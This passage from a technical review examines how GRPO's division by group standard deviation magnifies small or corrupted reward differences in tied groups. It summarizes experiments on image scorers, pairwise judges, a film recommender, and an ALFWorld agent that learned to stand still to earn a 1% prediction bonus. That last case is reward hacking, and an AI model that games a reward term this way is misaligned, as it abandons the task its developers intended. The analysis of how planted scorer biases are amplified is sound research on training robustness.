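A small spread makes the gain large, and one wildly wrong score does the opposite. Suppose a response's score exceeds the average of the other G − 1 scores by D, and let s_o be the spread of those others. The variance of the whole group splits into a part from the others and a part from the extreme score:

$$s^2 = \frac{G-1}{G}\,s_o^2 + \frac{G-1}{G^2}\,D^2$$

The extreme response lies D(G−1)/G above the group mean. Dividing by s gives its advantage, and dividing the gap between any two of the others, j and k, by s shows what is left of that gap:

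$$A_{\text{extreme}} = \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{\sqrt{1 + G s_o^2/D^2}}, \qquad A_j - A_k \approx \frac{G}{\sqrt{G-1}}\cdot\frac{c_j - c_k}{D} \quad \text{for large } D$$

As D grows, the extreme response's advantage approaches the bound √(G−1) and stops there. The gap between the other responses keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/D. In the spread group, let the scorer give one of the four wrong answers a score that is too high:

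| Score of the corrupted response | Its advantage | Four right answers | Other three wrong answers | Gap, right to wrong | Its advantage in mean-only GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −0.5 |
| 1 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 2.07 | +0.375 |
| 10 | +2.62 | −0.24 | −0.56 | 0.32 | +8.25 |
| 100 | +2.65 | −0.36 | −0.40 | 0.03 | +87 |

Raising the corrupted response's score from 10 to 100 hardly changes its advantage, but it removes nine tenths of the remaining contrast between right and wrong answers. The update still pushes the model toward responses like the corrupted one, but carries almost no signal about correctness. The right answers also get negative advantages because of subtracting the group mean, which a score of 10 raises to 1.75, so mean-only GRPO pushes them down too.

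Mean-only GRPO keeps the gap between right and wrong answers at 1 whatever the corrupted score is, but an advantage of 87 can outweigh the updates from every other prompt in the batch. Dividing by the group's spread confines most of the damage to one group. An extremely low score reverses the signs. After division, the response with that score gets an advantage near −2.65, and the other seven, right and wrong, get almost the same small positive one.

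### Magnified compared with what

The gain of 3,333 depends on the units of the scores. If the same scores run from 0 to 100, the gain is 33 and the advantages are identical. The gain's effect on training also depends on the optimizer. With plain gradient ascent, doubling every advantage is the same as doubling the learning rate. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that a constant factor on the gradient has hardly any effect with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, because AdamW rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient.

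Neither changes the weight of one prompt relative to the others. The natural comparison is with batch-level scaling, which divides the differences in all groups by one standard deviation S. GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation s, so its advantages are S/s times as large, and S/s is the group's relative weight. It is best to compute S after subtracting each group's mean, because the prompt-level offsets of reward models would otherwise inflate it.

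If S is 0.4, the spread group has a relative weight of 0.8 and a group with s = 0.01 has a relative weight of 40. Once one response in the tied group has received its bonus of 0.01, that group has a relative weight of about 120. In mean-only GRPO, the tied group would hardly have affected the update.

*TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason in fewer tokens, describes the same ratio in terms of squared advantages, whose sum in a group is multiplied by (s/S)² when S replaces s. Its S is computed over all the rewards in the batch, so it also includes differences between prompts. *TRiMS* made this change because it cut off long responses, which left many groups with very few passes. GRPO gave these groups large advantages, and training became unstable.

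*To Critic Or Not To Critic* measured how much group spreads vary during training, though in simulated control tasks rather than language tasks. In HalfCheetah and one version of Pendulum, the 95th-percentile spread stayed within about three times the 5th-percentile spread, so dividing by s rescales groups by similar factors. Across the experiments, GRPO with and without division scored within 0.003 of each other at every batch size, except in a different version of Pendulum, where GRPO with division fell behind. Division is risky in general, the paper explains, because it gives starting positions whose outcomes barely vary as much weight as those from which the policy has the most to learn.

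### The argument over dividing

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* makes the best-known objection, calling the effect a question-level difficulty bias. When nearly all responses to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, s is small, so dividing by it gives the question more weight. The paper points out that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages over a whole batch, which scales every question by the same factor. It proposes dropping the division by s, but its experiments do not isolate that change because its method, Dr. GRPO, also drops the division by response length. The main gain was that wrong answers became much shorter, and the paper attributes their excess length to the division by response length.

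Bay and Yearick make the difficulty bias exact for pass-or-fail scores. Let ū₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the passing responses and ū₋ the average over the failing ones. Each of the k passes has advantage √((G−k)/k), which adds up to √(k(G−k)), and the fails add up to the negative of the same number. Dividing by G gives

$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = s\,(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-), \qquad g_{\text{mean-only}} = s^2\,(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-)$$

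The updates under GRPO and mean-only GRPO both point from the failing responses toward the passing ones, and both are larger for an evenly split group than for a lopsided one. GRPO's update shrinks more slowly as the group becomes more lopsided. With one pass in eight, the factor scaling the update is 66% of its even-split value under GRPO and 44% under mean-only GRPO. Dividing by the spread therefore reduces the disadvantage of lopsided groups without making them dominate.

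In very large groups, s approaches √(p(1−p)), where p is the probability that a response passes. Mean-only GRPO then maximizes the average of p over the prompts, while GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. An extra percentage point of p therefore raises GRPO's objective about 2.3 times as much on a problem the model solves 5% or 95% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

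Bay and Yearick applied this to the Big-Math solve rates. Problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time receive 13.9% of the total update in mean-only GRPO and 24.7% in GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%, because rewards often don't vary within groups for very hard and very easy problems.

Whether this is a bias depends on the goal. In the same simulation, GRPO raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 0.99, while mean-only GRPO raised it to 0.88. But each of the 6,000 simulated problems had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not help or hurt another. The identity applies only to pass-or-fail scores.

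Ge and colleagues defend the division as a way of choosing the step size. With large groups, GRPO's average update for a prompt is ∇p/√(p(1−p)), the ordinary gradient with its own step size for each prompt. A standard rule in optimization is to make steps inversely proportional to the function's curvature, since long steps overshoot where the curvature is high. They prove that the curvature of p near the current parameters is at most a constant times √(p(1−p)), so dividing by that quantity gives longer steps where p is flatter. The resulting convergence guarantee is better than mean-only GRPO's if the spread, averaged over prompts and training steps, stays below 0.4. That is a mild condition, because the spread can never exceed 0.5.

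The proof assumes exact gradients, a simple log-linear policy and exactly one correct response per prompt. It also assumes that training on one prompt does not affect the others. Ge and colleagues checked this last assumption on a real model and found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at first but became increasingly coupled.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school mathematics problems with groups of eight, three random seeds and the learning rate that suited mean-only GRPO best. Final accuracy, in percent:

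| Scaling | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group spread (GRPO) | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Batch-level | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None (mean-only) | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

Results varied between seeds by 0.4 to 1.5 points. All three methods performed alike for the first 100 steps, and a gap opened as some problems became easy while others stayed hard. The methods ranked in the same order when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on harder problems, but with only one seed. On a problem set where the model could already solve 68%, the three methods finished within one standard deviation of each other, at 86.1% for mean-only GRPO, 85.9% for GRPO and 85.4% for batch-level scaling. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the small number of unsolved problems, which were similar in difficulty. They also acknowledge that the gain in a group of eight varies only from 2 to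 3, whereas in their theory it has no upper limit.

Their variant IS-GRPO keeps the division but draws each prompt with a probability proportional to its spread. Prompts with a small spread get a large weight but are rarely drawn. In the idealized model the two effects cancel, so the average update points along the gradient of the average success rate. This answers the objection about difficulty while keeping the adaptive step size. In the run on the largely solved set, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, one percentage point above mean-only GRPO.

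Smaller ablations give mixed results. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 on two seeds, against 0.526 for standard GRPO, a difference the paper describes as about the size of the variation between seeds. Tool-calling experiments in *GDPO* (2026) show a risk in dropping the division. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, using one reward for correct calls and another for correct format, produced the right format 76.3% of the time. Without the division, that rate was 0% averaged over five runs, while accuracy on the calls fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%.

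With graded scores, however, the evidence favors removing the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) scored responses with a Bradley–Terry reward model and found that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the trained model's answers. With sparse, noise-free scores, the division made little difference. The theory of Ge and colleagues covers only pass-or-fail scores from a perfect checker, so it does not contradict these results. Under such a checker, a small spread means that the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With a reward model, a small spread can also mean that all the responses are equally good, in which case the division enlarges only the scorer's errors.

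## Small corrupted differences in nearly tied groups

Take a group of G responses that all deserve the same score c, and suppose the scorer adds a bonus δ to k of them. The scores are then a pass-or-fail pattern of k ones and G − k zeros, multiplied by δ and shifted by c. With ε set to zero, neither the scale nor the shift affects GRPO's advantages, so they are the ones that k passes and G − k fails get from a verifier:

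$$A_{\text{bonus}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{no bonus}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

In an otherwise tied group, a bonus of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.0005 produce the same advantages. GRPO therefore makes the same update as it would under a pass-or-fail verifier that checked only for the target behaviour.

The two groups of eight show how much depends on the tie. One response in each group receives a bonus of 0.01:

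| | Tied group | Spread group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | one at 0.71, seven at 0.70 | four at 1, one at 0.01, three at 0 |
| Group spread s | 0.0033 | 0.499 |
| Advantage of the response with the bonus | +2.65 | −0.985 |
| Advantage of equally good responses without it | −0.38 | −1.005 |
| Gap that the bonus opens | 3.02 | 0.02 |
| Same gap in mean-only GRPO | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The same bonus creates a gap about 150 times as large in the tied group as in the spread group. In the spread group, the four right answers, each with an advantage of +1.00, still determine the direction of the update.

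The tie need not be exact. If the clean rewards have a spread s_c of their own that is unrelated to the bonus, the two variances add up and the gap becomes

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{s_c^2 + \delta^2\,k(G-k)/G^2}}$$

With a bonus of 0.01, a clean spread of 0.001 lowers the gap only from 3.02 to 2.89. A clean spread of 0.01 lowers it to 0.95, and a spread of 0.1 lowers it to 0.10.

### From one update to a corrupted policy

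A single full-size update does not corrupt a model. The argument that magnification does so over a whole training run rests on four premises:

1. In many groups, the clean rewards really are tied or nearly tied.
2. The corruption differs between the responses in those groups.
3. The stabilizing constant ε is small compared with the spread that the corruption creates.
4. The scorer favours the same feature from step to step.

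Answers with similar scores may have very different clean rewards. A scorer may shrink real differences by a constant factor, for example by giving 0.70 to 0.71 to answers that deserve anything from 0.2 to 0.9. Dividing by the spread then restores those differences. Wang and colleagues report that two image scorers, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, often give nearly identical scores to images made for the same prompt. Real ties are plausible because all eight images in a group start from the same random noise and differ only through randomness added during generation. But the scores would be just as close if the scorer could not tell better images from worse ones. Exact ties are common with pass-or-fail scores, but a small corrupted difference can enter such a group only through a second reward term, such as one for formatting.

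How often the corruption differs within a group depends on how common the target behaviour already is. If each response shows it with probability p, the share of mixed groups is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If each response shows a behaviour with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains responses both with and without it is 8% for p = 0.01, 34% for p = 0.05 and 99% for p = 0.5. For p = 0.01, a group of 64 raises the chance to 47%. A behaviour that the model never shows is not reinforced, however large the bonus. Graded features, such as the darkness of an image, almost always differ within a group.

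With the small values of ε that most implementations use, the premise about ε holds for any corruption large enough to worry about. When one response of eight has the bonus, the advantages are half their full size when δ is about 3ε, which is 0.0003 for an ε of 10⁻⁴. A bonus of 0.01 keeps 97% of its full advantage when ε is 10⁻⁴, but only 3% when ε is 0.1.

Whether the pushes add up depends on the last premise. Li and colleagues describe a case from their film recommender where the pushes do not add up. When the differences in a group are no larger than the sampling error of the vote shares, the advantages are still full size, but their signs depend on who happened to reply. For a title that one person in 40 named, the standard error is about 0.025, as large as the score itself. These errors favour different titles on different requests, so the model learns no common habit from them. The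 image scorers' flaws, by contrast, pointed the same way across prompts. Under UnifiedReward the images kept getting darker while their scores rose, and under HPSv2 image quality collapsed around step 160.

The flaws in the following experiments were accidental, so nobody knows the δ of the preference for dark images or how many groups were mixed. The researchers had to infer the corruption from the trained models' outputs.

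### Removing the division under a learned scorer

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, which introduces a training method called Darling, explains the problem as one of signal and noise. It writes each score as a true value f_i plus noise with variance τ², so that

$$s^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

Noise accounts for a share τ²/(Var(f) + τ²) of each group's squared advantages. The paper concludes that dividing by the group's standard deviation helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

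Dividing by a group's standard deviation doesn't change the share of its variance that comes from noise, only how much the group counts. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in every group. In one group the true values have a standard deviation of 0.2, so noise makes up 1% of the variance. In another they have a standard deviation of 0.01, so noise makes up 80%. If GRPO only subtracts the group mean, the second group supplies about 1% of the two groups' combined squared advantage, and noise makes up 2% of the total. With the division, the groups count equally, and noise makes up about 40%.

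To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled eight responses per prompt and scored them with Athene-RM-8B, a learned reward model. They trained one model with the division and one without it, and GPT-4o compared the answers of each with those of a reference model:

| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without division |
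|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate (%) | 32.6 | 57.0 | 61.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length (%) | 31.9 | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing (%) | 7.1 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| NoveltyBench, distinct answers | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. The researchers repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favoured diverse answers. Across the three pairs of runs and five measures, removing the division gave the better result in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was a drop of 0.9 points in creative writing, well inside the margin of error. The division made little difference on competition mathematics with pass-or-fail scores, as the formula predicts when τ is zero.

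These results fit the argument about tied groups, but another explanation is possible. Removing the division changes both the average size of the advantages and the relative weight of prompts. AdamW largely compensates for a change in average size, but Li and colleagues point out that such a change still shifts the balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The runs with the reward model used a penalty weight of 0.001 and the mathematics runs used none, so this shift could also explain why there was a difference only in the first setting. A run with batch-level scaling and a matched penalty would separate the two explanations.

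The division also accounts for little of the lost diversity. Training cut the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08, and removing the division raised it by only 0.20. The division mattered more with Darling's reward, which includes diversity. The number was then 3.35 with the division and 5.49 without it.

The signal-and-noise model also treats the scorer's errors as random, but a learned reward model gives the same response the same score every time. The win rates would look the same if the division had magnified a consistent preference instead of random errors.

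### Replacing scores with comparisons

Wang and colleagues call the effect an "illusory advantage". They factor the spread, s, out of the gradient formula and conclude that the size of the update is proportional to 1/s. That would be true if the differences in the numerator stayed fixed as s shrank, but s is computed from those differences and shrinks with them. The advantages in a nearly tied group are therefore no larger overall than in other groups. The weaker claim that trivial differences count as much as real ones does hold.

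Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores. A second model looks at two images at a time and picks the better one. For a group of eight this takes 28 comparisons, and each image's reward is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of images that } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

GRPO then normalizes the win rates as it would any other scores. Wang and colleagues argue that because win rates spread out between 0 and 1, small gaps in the raw scores no longer matter.

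They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt, under several rewards. Their own benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether an image shows what the prompt asked for. GenEval and T2I-CompBench are older tests of the same ability.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
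| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | not reported |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 |

Training on HPSv2 scores made the model worse on all three tests. Pref-GRPO did best on all three, and its largest gains over training on UnifiedReward scores were in rendering text (34.4 to 47.1) and logical reasoning (32.1 to 44.1).

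The third and fourth rows use the same scorer, so the difference between them isolates the change from scores to win rates. That change accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench and 0.85 of the 3.25 gained on GenEval. The rest came with the switch to a different model, the pairwise judge UnifiedReward-Think. The gains in text and reasoning also suggest that this judge understands prompts better, since neither has much to do with dark images.

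Wang and colleagues read the experiment differently, concluding that relative comparison is the main stabilizing factor because turning UnifiedReward's scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift toward dark images. Their evidence is a set of sample images, with no measurement of darkness. The numerical measures of image quality do not reflect the drift. Three that were not used in training all rose above the original model's values under HPSv2 and under UnifiedReward, although the researchers describe the resulting images as degraded. One of them, the aesthetic score, rose from 6.13 to 6.20 under HPSv2 and 6.31 under UnifiedReward.

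There is also reason to doubt that a larger spread is what helps. If the judge ranks eight images without contradicting itself, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.327. The advantages are then always ±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53, whether the eight images are nearly identical or very different. Plain GRPO already gave every group's advantages the same total size. The full ranking lowers the largest advantage a single image can get from 2.65 to 1.53, which may be why the drift slowed.

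The stronger objection is that a corrupted judge needs only a slight preference to produce a full-scale reward, because a win rate records which image won but not by how much. In the tied group, the response scoring 0.71 beats all seven others and has a win rate of 1, while the others beat none and have a win rate of 0. The bonus of 0.01 has become a reward difference of 1 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so mean-only GRPO, which skips that division, would no longer keep the bonus's effect small.

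The spread group fares worse, because there the plain score had diluted the bonus. Each right answer beats four wrong ones, the wrong answer with the bonus beats three, and the remaining three beat nobody:

| Response in the spread group | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Four right answers | +1.00 | +0.87 |
| Wrong answer with the 0.01 bonus | −0.985 | +0.33 |
| Three other wrong answers | −1.005 | −1.27 |

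Training on win rates would make a wrong answer more probable because it scored a hundredth of a point higher than the other wrong answers. Counting a tie as half a win for each side reduces this effect, but that answer still gets −0.24 while the other wrong answers get −1.20.

The example assumes that the judge detects a difference of 0.01 and always decides by it. A judge that compares two images directly may lack the flaw that a single-image scorer has, in which case the win rates work well because the judge is better than the scorer. Wang and colleagues tested robustness by reversing a random 10% of the judge's decisions during training. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still above every run that used scores. But random reversals turn an expected win rate of w into 0.1 + 0.8w, which is a shift and a change of scale, and GRPO cancels both apart from the added noise. A judge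 that always preferred the darker of two equally good images would change the order of the images, and no step in Pref-GRPO would correct that.

### One vote that counts as many

In Li and colleagues' film recommender, a film that only one of the n people answering a request named scores 1/n. The division can amplify that vote at most n-fold, which would give the film the same weight as one that all n people named.

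The Llama-3.2-3B run that combined the averaged score with division by the group spread diverged. Its output became close to random, with entropy rising from 0.28 to 7.6 and lists growing from 150 to more than 400 tokens. Training stayed stable with the same division but a pass-or-fail score based on one person's answer. With the averaged score but batch-level scaling, accuracy kept improving past the point where the first run had failed, from 23.9% of the named titles found at step 750 to 25.4% at step 1,500, though the KL divergence spiked as high as 10.6. The failure therefore needed both the averaged score and the division by the group spread, which is consistent with the tied-group formula.

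However, other runs support Li and colleagues' view that the n-fold effect is a worst case. When they trained Qwen3.5-2B on the averaged score with a control on list length, two of three seeds stayed stable. The third had one spike in KL divergence, to 392, and recovered within ten steps. KL divergence also spiked, to 263, in a larger model that they trained on pass-or-fail scores, so graded scores are not the only cause of such spikes. On Qwen3.5-2B, dividing by the group spread beat batch-level scaling for the averaged score by 0.58 points (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98).

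The worst case is rare because most titles have only one vote. If every match in a group has one vote, the scores are all 0 or 1/n, and the division cancels the factor 1/n and leaves ordinary pass-or-fail advantages. This does no harm, because a single vote is a real recommendation, not a scoring error. The distortion arises only where some list has a title with two or more votes. At the start of training, this happened at 5.8% of the positions compared, and at 26.3% for requests with ten or more replies.

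Harm did appear when the researchers chose requests in proportion to the number of replies, so that those with many replies came up most often. They averaged the score over one, two, four or all of the people who had answered, and measured the percentage of named titles that the model found on validation requests:

| People averaged over | Group spread | One fixed scale for all groups |
|---|---|---|
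| 1 | 24.00 | 23.52 |
| 2 | 24.26 | 24.00 |
| 4 | 24.65 | 24.67 |
| All | 23.68 | 24.86 |

With a fixed scale, accuracy rose as the score became less noisy. With division by the group spread, accuracy rose until the score averaged four people, then fell as more were added. Li and colleagues think this is probably because averaging over more people makes the steps between possible scores finer, and the division then inflates the smallest steps. Most of the loss was on requests that only one person had answered, where accuracy was 4.22 points lower than with one person's score. On those requests the averaged score is the same as the single person's score, so the loss must have come from updates on other requests.

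## Rewards made of several parts

A pass-or-fail score keeps the gain between 2 and 3 in a mixed group of eight, but only if it is the whole reward. Developers often add smaller terms for format, length, a judge's rating or progress through a task. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and good formatting another 0.01. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the formatting term hardly matters. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards differ only in formatting, and by the tied-group formula GRPO gives the formatting term full-size advantages almost regardless of how many points it is worth.

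### Groups in which every response passes or fails

If a model solves a problem with probability p, all eight responses in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 10% for p = 0.25, 43% for p = 0.1 and 66% for p = 0.05. All eight pass with the same probabilities when p is 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95 respectively. Under a pure pass-or-fail score, groups whose responses all fail or all pass contribute nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick estimate that such groups make up 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math.

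Adding a formatting term to the reward gives full-size advantages to groups whose responses differ only in formatting, which would otherwise have zero advantages. The squared advantages in any group with some spread add up to 8, so if half of all responses are well formatted, about 44% of the total comes from these groups. In mean-only GRPO, with a weight of 0.01 on the formatting term, their share would be about a ten-thousandth.

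A minor term can be useful in these groups. If all eight answers are correct and the developer wants short ones, it makes sense to reward the shorter answers. The term does harm when it is corrupted or when the model can earn it in a way that makes the main task harder.

Methods that treat groups without a correct answer differently depend on the reward being purely pass or fail. *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes sampling again whenever every response to a prompt fails, for example 20 more responses with more randomness. Training then discards the failures, keeps the successes and stores them in a buffer for reuse. The paper formally defines a response to such a prompt as high-quality if its advantage is positive. With pass-or-fail scores, only a correct answer can have a positive advantage. If the reward also included 0.01 for good formatting, one well-formatted wrong answer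 among 19 badly formatted wrong ones would have an advantage of √19, or 4.36, so it would count as high-quality. The code would have to check correctness separately to keep that answer out of the buffer.

### An agent that learned to stand still

The most detailed experiment on a minor term dominating a reward is in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a July preprint by an independent researcher. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. Each attempt could last up to 50 steps and earned 10 points for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.1 for each invalid action. Training ran for 150 updates, each using eight groups of four attempts.

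At every step, the model also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location and the state of a container. A fixed rule compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score Φ_t between 0 and 1. The bonus was the change in that score, multiplied by a coefficient λ of 0.1:

$$r_{\text{pred}}(t) = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \sum_t r_{\text{pred}}(t) = \lambda\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$$

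The intermediate scores cancel when added up over an attempt, so the bonus changes the total by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for a success. The design resembles potential-based shaping, which adds hints to a reward and provably leaves the best policy unchanged. But that proof requires a potential that does not depend on the policy, and Φ scores the policy's own predictions.

With the bonus, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34% by update 25, began to fall around update 45 and reached zero by update 85. The 8-billion-parameter model reached zero at update 65 and the smallest model at update 30. All three ended with perfect predictions, attempts that used all 50 steps, and no successes. Wang replayed the smallest model's attempts and found that it visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size, and repeated its previous action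 93% of the time. A model that stays in one place can predict what it will see. The paper's title refers to the old question of why, if the brain minimizes surprise, as some theories hold, creatures don't sit in a dark room forever.

### Why the coefficient cancels

Take a group in which all attempts fail. Attempt i has the total reward R_i = C + λq_i − p_i, where C is the same for all attempts, q_i is the total change in the prediction score, and p_i is the sum of the penalties for invalid actions. Let σ_q and σ_p be the standard deviations of q and p in the group. After GRPO subtracts the mean, C is gone. The advantage is

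$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(q_i - \bar q) - (p_i - \bar p)}{\sigma_{\lambda q - p} + \varepsilon} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma_q} \quad \text{when } \lambda\sigma_q \gg \max(\sigma_p, \varepsilon)$$

The limit holds because the denominator approaches λσ_q, so λ cancels. Reducing λ therefore has no effect until the bonus is so small that the penalties or ε outweigh it. In these experiments ε was 10⁻⁶.

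Wang tested this by training the 4-billion-parameter model with three coefficients. The success rates are averages over the last six checks during training, each on 32 tasks:

| Coefficient λ | Largest advantages in all-fail groups | Success rate at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0 |

Without the bonus, the success rate was 49.5%. The advantages show no trend over a tenfold range of the coefficient, as the proof predicts.

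However, as Wang points out, the runs would also show no dependence on λ if the penalties dominated, because the advantage would then approach −(p_i − p̄)/σ_p, which does not contain λ either. At λ = 0.01, the penalty for a single invalid action is ten times the largest possible bonus for a step. A healthy 1.7-billion-parameter model made invalid actions in 17% of steps, which alone would give the penalties a standard deviation of about 0.04. The bonus could therefore dominate only after invalid actions had become rare. Training runs without the bonus had the same penalties and did not collapse, and the collapsed models ended up with perfect predictions. This suggests that the bonus caused the collapse, but the logs did not record how much of the spread came from each term.

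### Why pooling the steps raises the bound

Advantages of 7 to 9 are impossible in an ordinary group of four. If the code uses the sample standard deviation, the bound for n samples is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for n = 4. The training framework, however, treated every step as a separate sample and calculated one mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group. Four attempts of 50 steps give 200 samples, which raises the bound to 14.1.

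A larger pool raises the bound because a rare event can stand out further from the rest. Suppose all four attempts fail and the prediction score changes at only four of the 200 steps, twice by +1 and twice by −1. With λ = 0.1, those steps score ±0.1 and the others 0. The standard deviation is 0.014, so the advantages of the four steps are about ±7. If one attempt succeeds instead, its last step scores 10 and raises the standard deviation to about 0.71. The advantages of a step with a bonus of 0.1 and a step without one then differ by only 0.14.

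Pooling also makes the limit on the total bonus ineffective. An agent whose prediction score alternates between 0 and 1 receives a bonus of +0.1 or −0.1 at every step, although the sum over the attempt never exceeds 0.1. The normalization uses the individual steps, where the spread is large, and never the sum.

Larger groups of attempts did not help. With the total number of attempts held constant, success reached zero at update 85 with groups of 4, update 135 with groups of 8 and update 80 with groups of 16. In the run with groups of 8, the share of groups with only failed attempts rose from about half to all. As the model succeeds less often, more groups contain only failures and the bonus determines more of the update, which lowers success further. Once every attempt fails and every prediction is right, neither the task reward nor the bonus changes the model any further.

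### Removing the bonus, the division or the all-fail groups

Wang then removed one component at a time. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column shows results from a separate test of the final model on 140 tasks.

| Training setup | End of training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| GRPO with the bonus | 1.0 | 0.7 |
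| The same, with all-fail groups dropped | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| Mean-only GRPO with the bonus | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Mean-only GRPO, no bonus | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| GRPO with random noise in place of the bonus | 23.4 | not tested |

Training collapsed only when the bonus, the division and the all-fail groups were all present. Dropping the all-fail groups discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each update, which may be why that run ended lower than the mean-only runs. Even when the bonus did no harm, it didn't help, since mean-only GRPO did at least as well without it.

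The random noise had the same variance per step as the bonus, but the model could not influence it. The noise roughly halved the success rate, but the model did not get stuck failing. Magnified noise wastes updates, but the success rate seems to collapse to zero only when the reward includes a term that the model can learn to increase.

Results from other ways of calculating the advantage suggest the same cause. A method that groups more finely, by step, but still divides by the group's standard deviation collapsed to zero. With the same bonus, PPO, a leave-one-out baseline and batch-level scaling all avoided collapse, ending at 37.5%, 40.6% and 48.4%. The leave-one-out and batch-level runs ended 4 and 7 points below the same methods without the bonus, which is within the noise of a single run.

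Collapse was also hard to reverse. In one run, Wang removed the division after the success rate had been at zero for 70 updates, and the rate was still zero 50 updates later. Gradually reducing the coefficient λ to zero over training did not prevent collapse, because collapse began while λ was still about 0.07. A faster schedule, which removed the bonus during the early period of improvement, left the model at 40.1%.

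The bonus can do harm even when attempts do not tie exactly on the main task. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an attempt earns a graded score from 0 to 1 for how well the purchased item matches the request. The bonus cut the success rate from 60.4% to 1.0% in a small version of the shop and from 29.2% to 0.5% in the full version. In the small version, removing the division restored the success rate to 59.4%.

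The size of these effects makes chance an unlikely explanation. All eleven runs in ALFWorld and WebShop that kept both the bonus and the unmodified division collapsed, and Wang published cryptographic hashes of predictions before the relevant runs finished. Wang predicted that the largest model would collapse last, but the 4-billion-parameter model did. Wang also predicted that a different bonus, for improvements in prediction accuracy, would be safe with the division, but the success rate was 28.1% with that bonus and 49.5% without a bonus.

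Smaller differences are much less certain. Most settings used a single random seed, and a check on 32 tasks has a sampling error of almost 9 points. All the models belong to one family, the training budget was a quarter of the usual one, and nobody has published an independent replication. The exact numbers also depend on pooling steps, which ordinary single-response GRPO does not include.

The bonus correctly measured what it was meant to measure, but the model found an unwanted way to earn it, so this was not a planted corruption either. The study therefore shows that a 1% term can take over a reward when the model can exploit it, but not how much a planted preference for some harmless feature would change a model, because such a preference would not necessarily reduce success or create more all-fail groups.

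### Normalizing each part separately

Some researchers respond to the problem of combined rewards by normalizing every part before adding them. If r_ik is the score of response i on part k, with group mean r̄_k and standard deviation s_k, and w_k is a weight, then

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{s_k}$$

*GDPO* proposes this kind of decoupling, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* lists PAPO as a related method that uses decoupled advantages to add rubric scores to a main reward. MO-GRPO is the version in which all weights are 1.

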